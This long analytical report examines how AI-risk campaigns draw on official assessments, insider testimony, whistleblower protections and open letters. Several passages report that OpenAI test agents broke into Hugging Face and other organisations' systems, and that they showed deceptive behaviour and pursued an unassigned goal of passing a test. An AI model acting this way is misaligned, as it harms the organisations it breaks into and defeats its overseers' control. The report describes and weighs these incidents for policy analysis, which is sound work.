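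OpenAI's change of mind is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the new reading may also suit the company. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" hides managers' decisions. They warn that investigators who study the model and neglect the company's choices may end up building the company's legal defence. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, similarly treats deceptive behaviour in a test as evidence about the developer's precautions, not about any will in the software. She wants compulsory testing, incident reporting and liability.

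The incidents are strong evidence that leading developers cannot yet reliably contain their agents. They are fairly good evidence that training can produce goals nobody assigned, though the goal here was only to pass a test. They establish little about superintelligence.

Whether these events count as loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, speaking in November 2026, called them "significant loss of control events". The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and could hardly have directed or stopped the agents before then. By this definition, it lost control for a time and then regained it. A campaign can accurately say that OpenAI lost control if it also mentions the recovery.

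Vivid retellings can distract from evidence of this quality. In a widely shared account of the incident, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading", although he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing had to improve. Marcus (2026) endorsed the criticism in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. The argument was then about Patel's language, on which his critics had the better case, rather than OpenAI's controls.

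### Which problems get a report

An accurately quoted report may still mislead if its writers chose the subject because it was already famous. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, tested for this in human rights work. They counted Amnesty International's publications on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000, a total of 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases. They then used regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to find what predicted the number of publications on each country in each year.

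They measured abuse mainly by the political terror score, which rates a state's violence against its citizens from 1 to 5. They compared its influence with that of national wealth, army size, foreign aid, the number of local non-governmental organisations and coverage of abuses in the *Economist* and *Newsweek*. They also interviewed 68 people at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch.

Abuse mattered a good deal. In the models that use the Amnesty-based score, one more point of terror went with about 25% more background reports and 80% more press releases, other things being equal. But other factors mattered too:

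- **Media coverage.** One more story in each magazine went with about 24% more press releases. It had no clear effect on background reports.
- **Wealth.** A doubling of national income went with about 9% more press releases.
- **US military aid.** More aid went with slightly more background reports, but this result changed with the statistical technique.
- **Habit.** Countries that Amnesty had covered heavily one year tended to get more coverage the next.

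The raw counts show the same pattern. More press releases covered the United States than any other country. North Korea, which had the worst terror score, appeared on neither list of the ten most covered countries. Of the countries with the ten deadliest conflicts, only Rwanda made either list.

Amnesty staff gave sensible reasons for focusing on powerful states and famous cases. Powerful states set an example to others, and criticising them answers the charge that Amnesty picks on poor countries. Famous cases also raise money, some of which funds work on obscure ones. Ron and colleagues found that Amnesty's press releases and media coverage influenced each other, so the group was partly following a news agenda it had helped to set. They caution that the number of publications is only one measure of information politics and that their measure of media coverage was rough.

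Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI reporting, and one would be hard to design. Ron and colleagues could compare publications with a score for abuse, but there is no agreed score for how dangerous a company's AI is. Still, there are signs that publicity has a similar influence on AI reporting. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the most publicised AI failure of the summer and released it as world leaders gathered in New York. The choice was reasonable, since such briefs are for emerging issues, but Amnesty's press officers would have chosen the same topic for its publicity.

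The effect of a subject's power on reporting is harder to interpret. Reports on frontier AI concentrate on a few rich American companies, but those companies build most of the systems in question, so they are probably the most important subjects. Amnesty's attention to wealthy states, by contrast, pulled it away from some of the worst abuse.

Unequal access to companies probably distorts AI reporting more than their fame does. Amnesty could write about a closed country from the testimony of exiles, and Ron and colleagues found no significant link between a country's political openness and how much Amnesty published on it. AI evaluators have few substitutes for access, apart from employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI published its incidents and let investigators in, so they are documented in detail. A developer that discloses nothing may have done worse and left no evidence of it. Campaigners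 who quote the available reports will therefore tend to press hardest on the more open companies, which gives the others a reason to disclose little.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They dropped subjects that the 2025 edition had included, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The report is therefore now more useful to a campaign about superintelligence than to one about copyright or data centres.

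### Verdict

The Global Call's organisers cite independent technical studies of deceptive behaviour and resistance to control in AI systems when they ask governments to set red lines.

Campaigners publish their own reports. PauseAI's proposal combines a forecast of falling training costs with a request for a treaty, and *A Narrow Path* calls for governments to prevent superintelligence. Scorecards of company pledges are also campaigners' reports, though they are mainly a form of accountability politics.

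Resting a prohibition on an official assessment is provisionally classed as "used by others". The clearest case is the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he welcomed the September brief and urged member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. The panel had not recommended anything like this, and Guterres did not ask for a ban. The classification would change to "used" if a single campaign document cited either official body in asking a government for a prohibition.

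## Testimony from inside AI companies

A developer's staff are potentially the best witnesses for a campaign against advanced AI. They sit in the meetings where managers set deadlines, and some read the monitoring records, whereas outside evaluators see only what the developer lets them see.

Employees can make what they know public, or at least official, in four main ways. They can resign and explain why, write internal complaints that later leak, report to a regulator under legal protection, or sign a joint statement while keeping their jobs.

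| Act | What the speaker risks | What the audience can verify | What the company can do to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public resignation | Salary, unvested shares, future jobs in the field | That the person worked there and left; seldom what colleagues said in private | Make departing staff promise not to criticise it |
| Internal complaint that leaks | Dismissal, and perhaps a lawsuit over confidentiality | The wording and date, if a journalist has seen the document | Search devices, restrict access, fire the suspected source |
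| Protected disclosure to a regulator | Retaliation that is illegal but hard to prove | Nothing until the regulator acts, though the regulator can demand records | Very little lawfully, except to resolve the problem first |
| Collective statement by serving staff | Promotion or the job, unless the employer approves | The number of signers and the published names | Discourage signing, or endorse the statement and so soften it |

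Disclosure to a regulator allows the most thorough checking, but it helps a campaign least in the short run because the public may never hear of it.

### Leaving and speaking out

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. When a former employee says nothing critical, outsiders cannot tell whether that person is content or bound by such an agreement.

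In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, summarises what they asked companies to accept:

- no agreements that bar staff from criticising a company over risks;
- an anonymous internal process for raising concerns;
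- a culture in which staff can criticise the company to regulators and the public;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers asked for freedom to speak, not for limits on AI itself. The last request was the hardest for a company to grant because it let employees decide when the internal process had failed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model its basic knowledge. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. He urged other researchers to "call for different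 conditions". According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he thought slowing the race might take agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances in capability.

Coxon reported little misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead it to do, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes him more believable but gives a campaign less to cite. His most informative claim was that executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press and admit to fear in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave him some support by replying publicly that he was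 correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's resignation was therefore mainly symbolic politics, with a little new information.

Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon may have hastened this, but he can't have been the only cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already suggested slowing down in a July interview, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

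### Complaints that leak

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before that break-in. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the story. The employees wrote in emails that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols.

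This is probably the best insider evidence so far. The employees described what the company was doing at the time, before anything had gone wrong, and reporters saw the messages. But the evidence supports the view that the summer's incidents were engineering failures at least as well as it supports a ban.

Legislators used the leak to confront OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They pointed out that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the warnings. They asked the company to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to answer their questions by 13 November.

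The same letter concerned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had fired around the start of October. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, one of the two groups that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.

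OpenAI and the three employees disagree about why it fired them. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, the other investigating group. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, OpenAI said that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the breach was.

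Outsiders cannot settle why OpenAI fired the safety researchers. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because of who they were. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", which an independent inquiry could check. Meanwhile, other employees may well conclude that talking to a safety group is dangerous, whatever OpenAI intended.

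Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent board members a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document that he had checked for sensitive material, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims.

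His worry about theft looks more reasonable since October 2026, when federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had complained for years about how easily anyone inside could read about other teams' work. If OpenAI now restricts access, as those employees wanted, each of them will see less and so have less to testify about.

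### Signing as a group

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by staff of AI companies, has far more names than the 2024 letter. The signers want Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signers believe this automation could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

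The employees' open letter does not ask for a ban. A government could grant its request in full by funding ways to verify a slowdown and negotiating rules for one, while every company kept training at today's speed. The signers do not name any system or activity to forbid, or any condition that would trigger a halt. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that so many people signed because the request is this limited.

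The signers' comments support his reading. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to "coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he considers a planned response better than a panicked one. A campaign that counted every signer as a supporter of prohibition would misrepresent many of them.

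Signing seems to have done most people little harm. According to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Even so, a GitHub user copied the list on launch day and found that 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Readers have to trust the organisers, who include the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that those people exist and work where they say.

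More than 1,300 people had signed the petition by 4 August, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026), in which the New Jersey Democrat endorsed it and called for mandatory rules. By early October the total was 1,386. The reports on the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation came between those dates, so neither can have persuaded many more staff to sign. Perhaps most staff who were willing to sign already had.

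### Why believe an insider?

People usually trust insiders because they have access that outsiders lack and because they lose money or a career by speaking. Both are good reasons, but they support less than campaigners might like.

Inside access matters most for claims about what a company is doing now. The two OpenAI employees knew whether anyone was monitoring the tests, and almost nobody outside the company did. Access matters less for Coxon's forecast that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI. He has seen the pace of progress up close, which gives his forecast some weight, but outsiders can judge much of the argument for themselves.

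Insiders who speak up are also an unusual group. People often join safety teams because they already worry about AI, so their alarm partly reflects who applied. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes Wang's guess that the petition's signers were 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies. The rest may disagree, be afraid or be uninterested, and after the OpenAI exit agreements their silence shouldn't be taken as reassurance.

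Giving up money shows that a speaker is sincere, though sincere people can be wrong. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Kokotajlo put a much larger sum at risk. The motives of current employees who sign a petition are harder to judge because they usually still own shares. A slowdown might lower the value of those shares, or it might raise it by protecting the leading companies from newer rivals.

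While still at OpenAI, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what it did and very happy that he could say so. Resentment is a fair worry when a speaker has just lost a job, but it cannot explain an opinion he held before his dismissal. It may still affect his account of the dismissal itself.

Sceptics also say that warnings advertise the product, since a machine that could end humanity must be powerful. This suspicion is reasonable when the speaker is a chief executive who is still selling the product. It is much less convincing in Coxon's case, because he gave up his shares and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". It doesn't apply to the leaked emails, because news that a company neglected to monitor its tests would not attract customers.

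An official with limited time should give the most weight to specific, dated claims about current practice and treat an insider's prediction as one informed opinion.

### The New York City Council hearing

Insiders who publish a post or a letter rarely face questions at the same hearing as their former employers, but on 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from both. Coxon testified, and Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives. Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had invited other employees to come forward publicly or in confidence.

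The former employees mostly repeated earlier warnings, and the companies' answers were more useful to campaigners. Menin asked each company representative to put a number on the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. She added that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Campaigners can quote that standard back to OpenAI whenever it starts a new training run. Asked about the three dismissals, Dwyer said that she had not been involved and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

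The city council is considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines on AI companies that break the law, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, and create a city-run "kill switch". The hearing put the issue on a legislature's agenda, which is a first-stage result. A city has little power over models that companies train elsewhere.

### Legal protection and support groups

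Ordinary American whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law. The signers of the 2024 letter complained that this did not help them, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Newer laws are meant to protect people who report such dangers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest companies must also offer staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

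The act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not disclosures to a newspaper or METR. It would therefore probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR, even if he had reported a grave danger in them. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports, which will give campaigners some idea of how many there are.

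A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of listed EU laws, and since August 2026 the list has included the AI Act. Unlike California's law, the directive also protects workers who go public, if they first reported to the authorities and got no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent. An employer that then dismisses them has to prove that it had another reason. The directive concerns breaches of law, but neglecting a severe risk can itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks.

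US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and of a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, even where no other law applied. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

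Another federal proposal, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could weaken California's law. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office says it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the draft would remove the employment protections in SB 53.

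A new law is of little use to employees who don't know whether it applies to them, and asking a colleague may be risky. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded by Karl Koch, runs a service called Third Opinion, in which an employee describes a worry without revealing confidential details and the group puts the question to independent experts. In 2025 it also began pressing AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Another group, Psst.org, lets people deposit information securely and looks for others with the same concern, so that they don't have to come forward alone. Older organisations such as the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center support Grassley's bill.

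None of these groups needs to support a ban on AI, and their neutrality is probably useful, because an employee who is unsure whether something is wrong would be more hesitant to call a campaign that had already taken a side.

### Verdict

Public resignation, the leaked complaint, disclosure to a regulator and the collective staff statement are all "used by others".

Coxon comes closest to a case of insider testimony used to seek a prohibition, since he raised the possibility of a temporary ban. But he acted alone, addressed other researchers more than any government, and made no firm request for a prohibition. The OpenAI employees whose emails leaked wanted better monitoring. The 20 House Democrats who cited them asked one company to continue a pause that it had chosen itself. In at least one documented case, insiders went to a regulator. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI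 whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about agreements that they said illegally stopped staff from warning officials. Their complaint was about the right to report, and they did not ask for any AI system to be banned. The signers of Pacing the Frontier asked for the means to slow down.

The verdict on resignations would change to "used" if a prohibition campaign brought a former employee before a specific government to ask for a ban. Current employees would find this harder, because most signatories of their petition would not have signed if it had asked for a ban.

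## Open letters and lists of signatories

Campaigners use open letters to show officials how many people worry about a danger, and whether people who otherwise disagree share that worry. An expert report can show how serious the danger is, but not these things. Signatures from four hundred professors give a demand authority. When Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, sign the same letter, a cautious politician can support the demand without seeming partisan. A hundred thousand signatures from members of the public suggest that some voters care.

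Signers also learn who else shares their concerns. On the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the organisers write that they want "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a published list removes that fear. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave much the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

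### Seven letters compared

The main letters about the dangers of advanced AI are these. A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

| Letter | Date | Length | Request | Deadline | Signatories at launch | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | March 2023 | About 600 words | AI labs stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately | Over 1,000 | Over 30,000 |
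| Extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | May 2023 | 22 words | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | None | Over 350 | — |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | About 180 words | Governments agree on red lines, with robust enforcement | End of 2026 | Over 200 people | Over 300 people and 90 organisations (July 2026) |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | 30 words | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it | None | Hundreds | 134,015 (June 2026) |
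| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 4 March 2026 | 33 principles | Human control of AI, including a conditional ban on superintelligence | None | — | 908 people and 313 organisations (November 2026) |
| Team Human | 3 October 2026 | 24 words | A global slowdown through international agreements | None | Over 60 online creators | — |
| Scientists' letter on AI and cybersecurity | 13 October 2026 | About 370 words | Developers isolate models that can carry out cyberattacks; an international body records containment failures | Immediately, for isolation | About 400 | 499 (19 October 2026) |

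Some of these figures are uncertain. The press release for the Statement on Superintelligence is dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that the statement launched on 22 October 2025. A week after the launch, the Center for AI Safety put the total at over 50,000 signatories. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed 134,015 on its list of open letters, yet in late July the statement's own site showed only 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group. The totals may differ because one includes partner petitions that the other leaves out. Until the institute explains the gap, a campaigner would be safer quoting the smaller number.

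Reporters also gave different totals for the scientists' letter. A wire story, published by NDTV as *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, reported more than 200 signatories on the day of publication. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported more than 400 the same day, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 six days later. Signatures were probably still arriving as the reporters wrote.

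In mid-September, a Scripps News headline read *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Ekō's *The Human Statement*, the public petition for the Pro-Human declaration, had 340,000 names against a target of one million. The millions may be the combined membership of the unions, churches and other groups that endorsed the declaration, and those members have not necessarily read it.

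### Breadth against precision

Each detail in an open letter can give someone a reason not to sign. The two letters of 2023 illustrate this because they came out two months apart and drew on many of the same worries. The pause letter appeared days after OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It set a threshold (GPT-4) and a period (six months), and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Critics could therefore ask why it chose six months, why it chose GPT-4, and who would check compliance.

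The signers of the Center for AI Safety's statement said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though they had not signed the pause letter. The statement included no specific policy or commitment, so a signer could favour a ban, a licensing system or more safety research at their own company.

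The Statement on Superintelligence is unusual because it is short and calls for a real prohibition, yet attracted a very mixed group of signatories. Hardin lists a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. It drew them partly by leaving the hardest questions open. Nobody has said who would decide that scientists had reached a "broad scientific consensus", or how much support would count as "strong public buy-in". Someone who expects those conditions never to be met can sign alongside someone who expects developers to meet them in five years. A legislature drafting the ban would have to choose between their positions.

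The Future of Life Institute and its partners solved the problem differently in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, by covering a wide range of causes. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises reporting by The Verge, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. They did not know who else was coming, and the organisers deliberately excluded industry. The 33 principles they produced range from child protection to monopolies, so a teachers' union and a conservative family institute could each find a cause they cared about.

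A signature on a long text can leave unclear what the signer supports. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supported the "spirit" of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* but published a supplement, which appears beneath the declaration. In it, the institute added eight policies on workers' rights and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Another signer, Mustafa Suleyman, runs Microsoft's AI division, which set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. His signature doesn't show whether he sincerely wants the race to stop or reads the clause on superintelligence as no obstacle to his team's work.

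*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) is the most practical of the seven. It asks organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks to disconnect those models from the internet (airgapping) as a first step. It also calls for an international body to set standards for models that need a connection and to receive reports of every security incident in which containment failed. Those reports would eventually become public.

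They could be this specific because they asked for little. They also avoided the dispute over whether the summer's break-ins came from misaligned models or careless security, saying that people can see the incidents either way and that both problems need work. Yann LeCun, who blames leaky test environments, could have signed without changing his mind. He did not, which shows that some experts will not sign even a carefully balanced text.

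A campaign that wants a law needs wording that officials can use. A minister can ask a company whether it has airgapped a particular model, but a phrase like "global priority" doesn't give her a specific question to ask. Some letters are narrower, such as PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind about a single pledge. The vague letters probably still help the precise ones, since a professor is more willing to sign a technical demand once the general worry has become respectable.

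### Reading the Global Call's list

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* displays 65 of its more than 300 individual signatories, with their positions. These names show what an official can and cannot learn from a list of signatories.

- **Employers.** Six of the 65 hold posts at leading American developers. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of its co-founders, Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The others work at Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. Most of the rest are academics or run non-profits, and several of those non-profits campaign on AI.
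- **Countries.** Four work at institutions in Beijing, three of them at Tsinghua University. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of frontier models, signed as an organisation. This is useful against the objection that China would never discuss limits, though professors do not speak for the Chinese government.
- **Politicians.** The list has former presidents of Colombia, Peru and Ireland and a former prime minister of Italy. Six others were serving legislators when they signed or when the page listed them: two British peers, two members of the European Parliament, a deputy in Italy and a state senator in California.

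None of the 65 was a serving head of government or cabinet minister, and none sat in the US Congress, although the call asks governments to act. Former leaders can sign freely because they no longer have to carry out what they ask for. Also missing are the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and anyone based in India, which hosted the February 2026 summit where the organisers hoped states would endorse the first red lines. The full list of 300 might fill some of these gaps, but organisers normally display their most impressive names.

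Signing commits a signatory to very little. The organisers do not endorse any specific red line, and they warn that their published answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". Pachocki has said that governments should agree on limits, without saying which limits or binding OpenAI to any. Even Z.ai made no promise about its own models, because the text is a request for governments to make the rules.

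Still, the list shows that some insiders also want international rules. An official who meets OpenAI's lobbyists can ask them whether they agree with the company's chief scientist.

### What the addressees did next

No leading lab paused in 2023, even though the pause letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

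The extinction statement addressed nobody in particular, but governments soon used similar language. In November 2023 the countries at the Bletchley summit declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The extinction statement may have made it easier for them to agree on such language. However, Britain had other reasons to hold the summit, and the governments there did not commit to any prohibition.

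The Global Call's signatories asked governments for an agreement that would be in operation by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet reached one, and the organisers now hope that negotiations will at least have opened by then.

The White House did not take up the Pro-Human principles either. According to TAG24, critics there and in Silicon Valley accused the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Six companies later signed a voluntary White House accord committing them to internal controls and outside assessment. The declaration's signers had rejected industry self-regulation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the commitments go little further than what the companies were already doing, but the text leaves room for turning them into law.

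Within a week of Team Human's demand, two members of Congress said that slowing AI development was not an option, though they may not have been thinking of the campaign. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, made the remarks on 8 October. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. Both want developers to keep a "kill switch", and Lieu has introduced a bill with a Republican colleague that would require one. The Pro-Human signers also want an off-switch, so one of their milder demands has support in both parties, while their proposed ban on superintelligence does not.

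The letter that scientists signed in October partly overlaps with an earlier government proposal. Riehl reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports. Nearly 70 of the signatories work in Canada, so he would have a ready group of supporters if he pursued the idea.

The companies moved furthest on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence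 becomes relative to people".

This is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than anything the companies had said when the statement appeared thirteen months earlier. But over the summer the companies had disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and growing public concern and the Democrats' midterm victories had made legislation more likely. Any of these explains the change at least as well as the statement does.

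### Cheap signatures and famous names

Signing an open letter takes a minute and has no consequences for most people. The usual example of a signatory who acted against a letter's aims is Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, as saying of the company staff who signed July's petition that "they don't want a pause".

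The risks of signing depend on the signer. Bannon and Rice each risked criticism from their own side for appearing together, and a professor who signs a technical letter risks being wrong in front of colleagues. Organisers can also spend money to support a list. When the Future of Life Institute launched the Pro-Human declaration, it was already spending $8 million on advertisements to voters in five states.

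Some signatures are not genuine. In its first days, the pause letter listed people who had not signed it, including LeCun. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or can point to a public statement. These checks work well for a few hundred prominent people, but it isn't feasible to interview 134,015 signatories.

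Relying on fame is another weak point. Team Human's website prominently displays its creators' combined total of over 300 million subscriptions. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure does not count unique people, signatures or supporters of the petition. Someone may subscribe to Mark Rober's engineering videos without agreeing with him about treaties.

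Celebrities are not a good source on whether AI will escape control, but they can reasonably say that the public should decide whether to take the risk, which is half of what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Songwriters and YouTubers can also reach people who would never read an expert report. They are practicing ordinary symbolic politics when they try to make people feel the danger, which the Center for AI Safety says a policy paper cannot do.

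Expertise does not settle matters either, because experts sign opposing letters, and an official who receives them has to judge the arguments herself. In June 2026, security specialists wrote to the US commerce secretary demanding an end to export controls on Anthropic's most capable class of models. They argued that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

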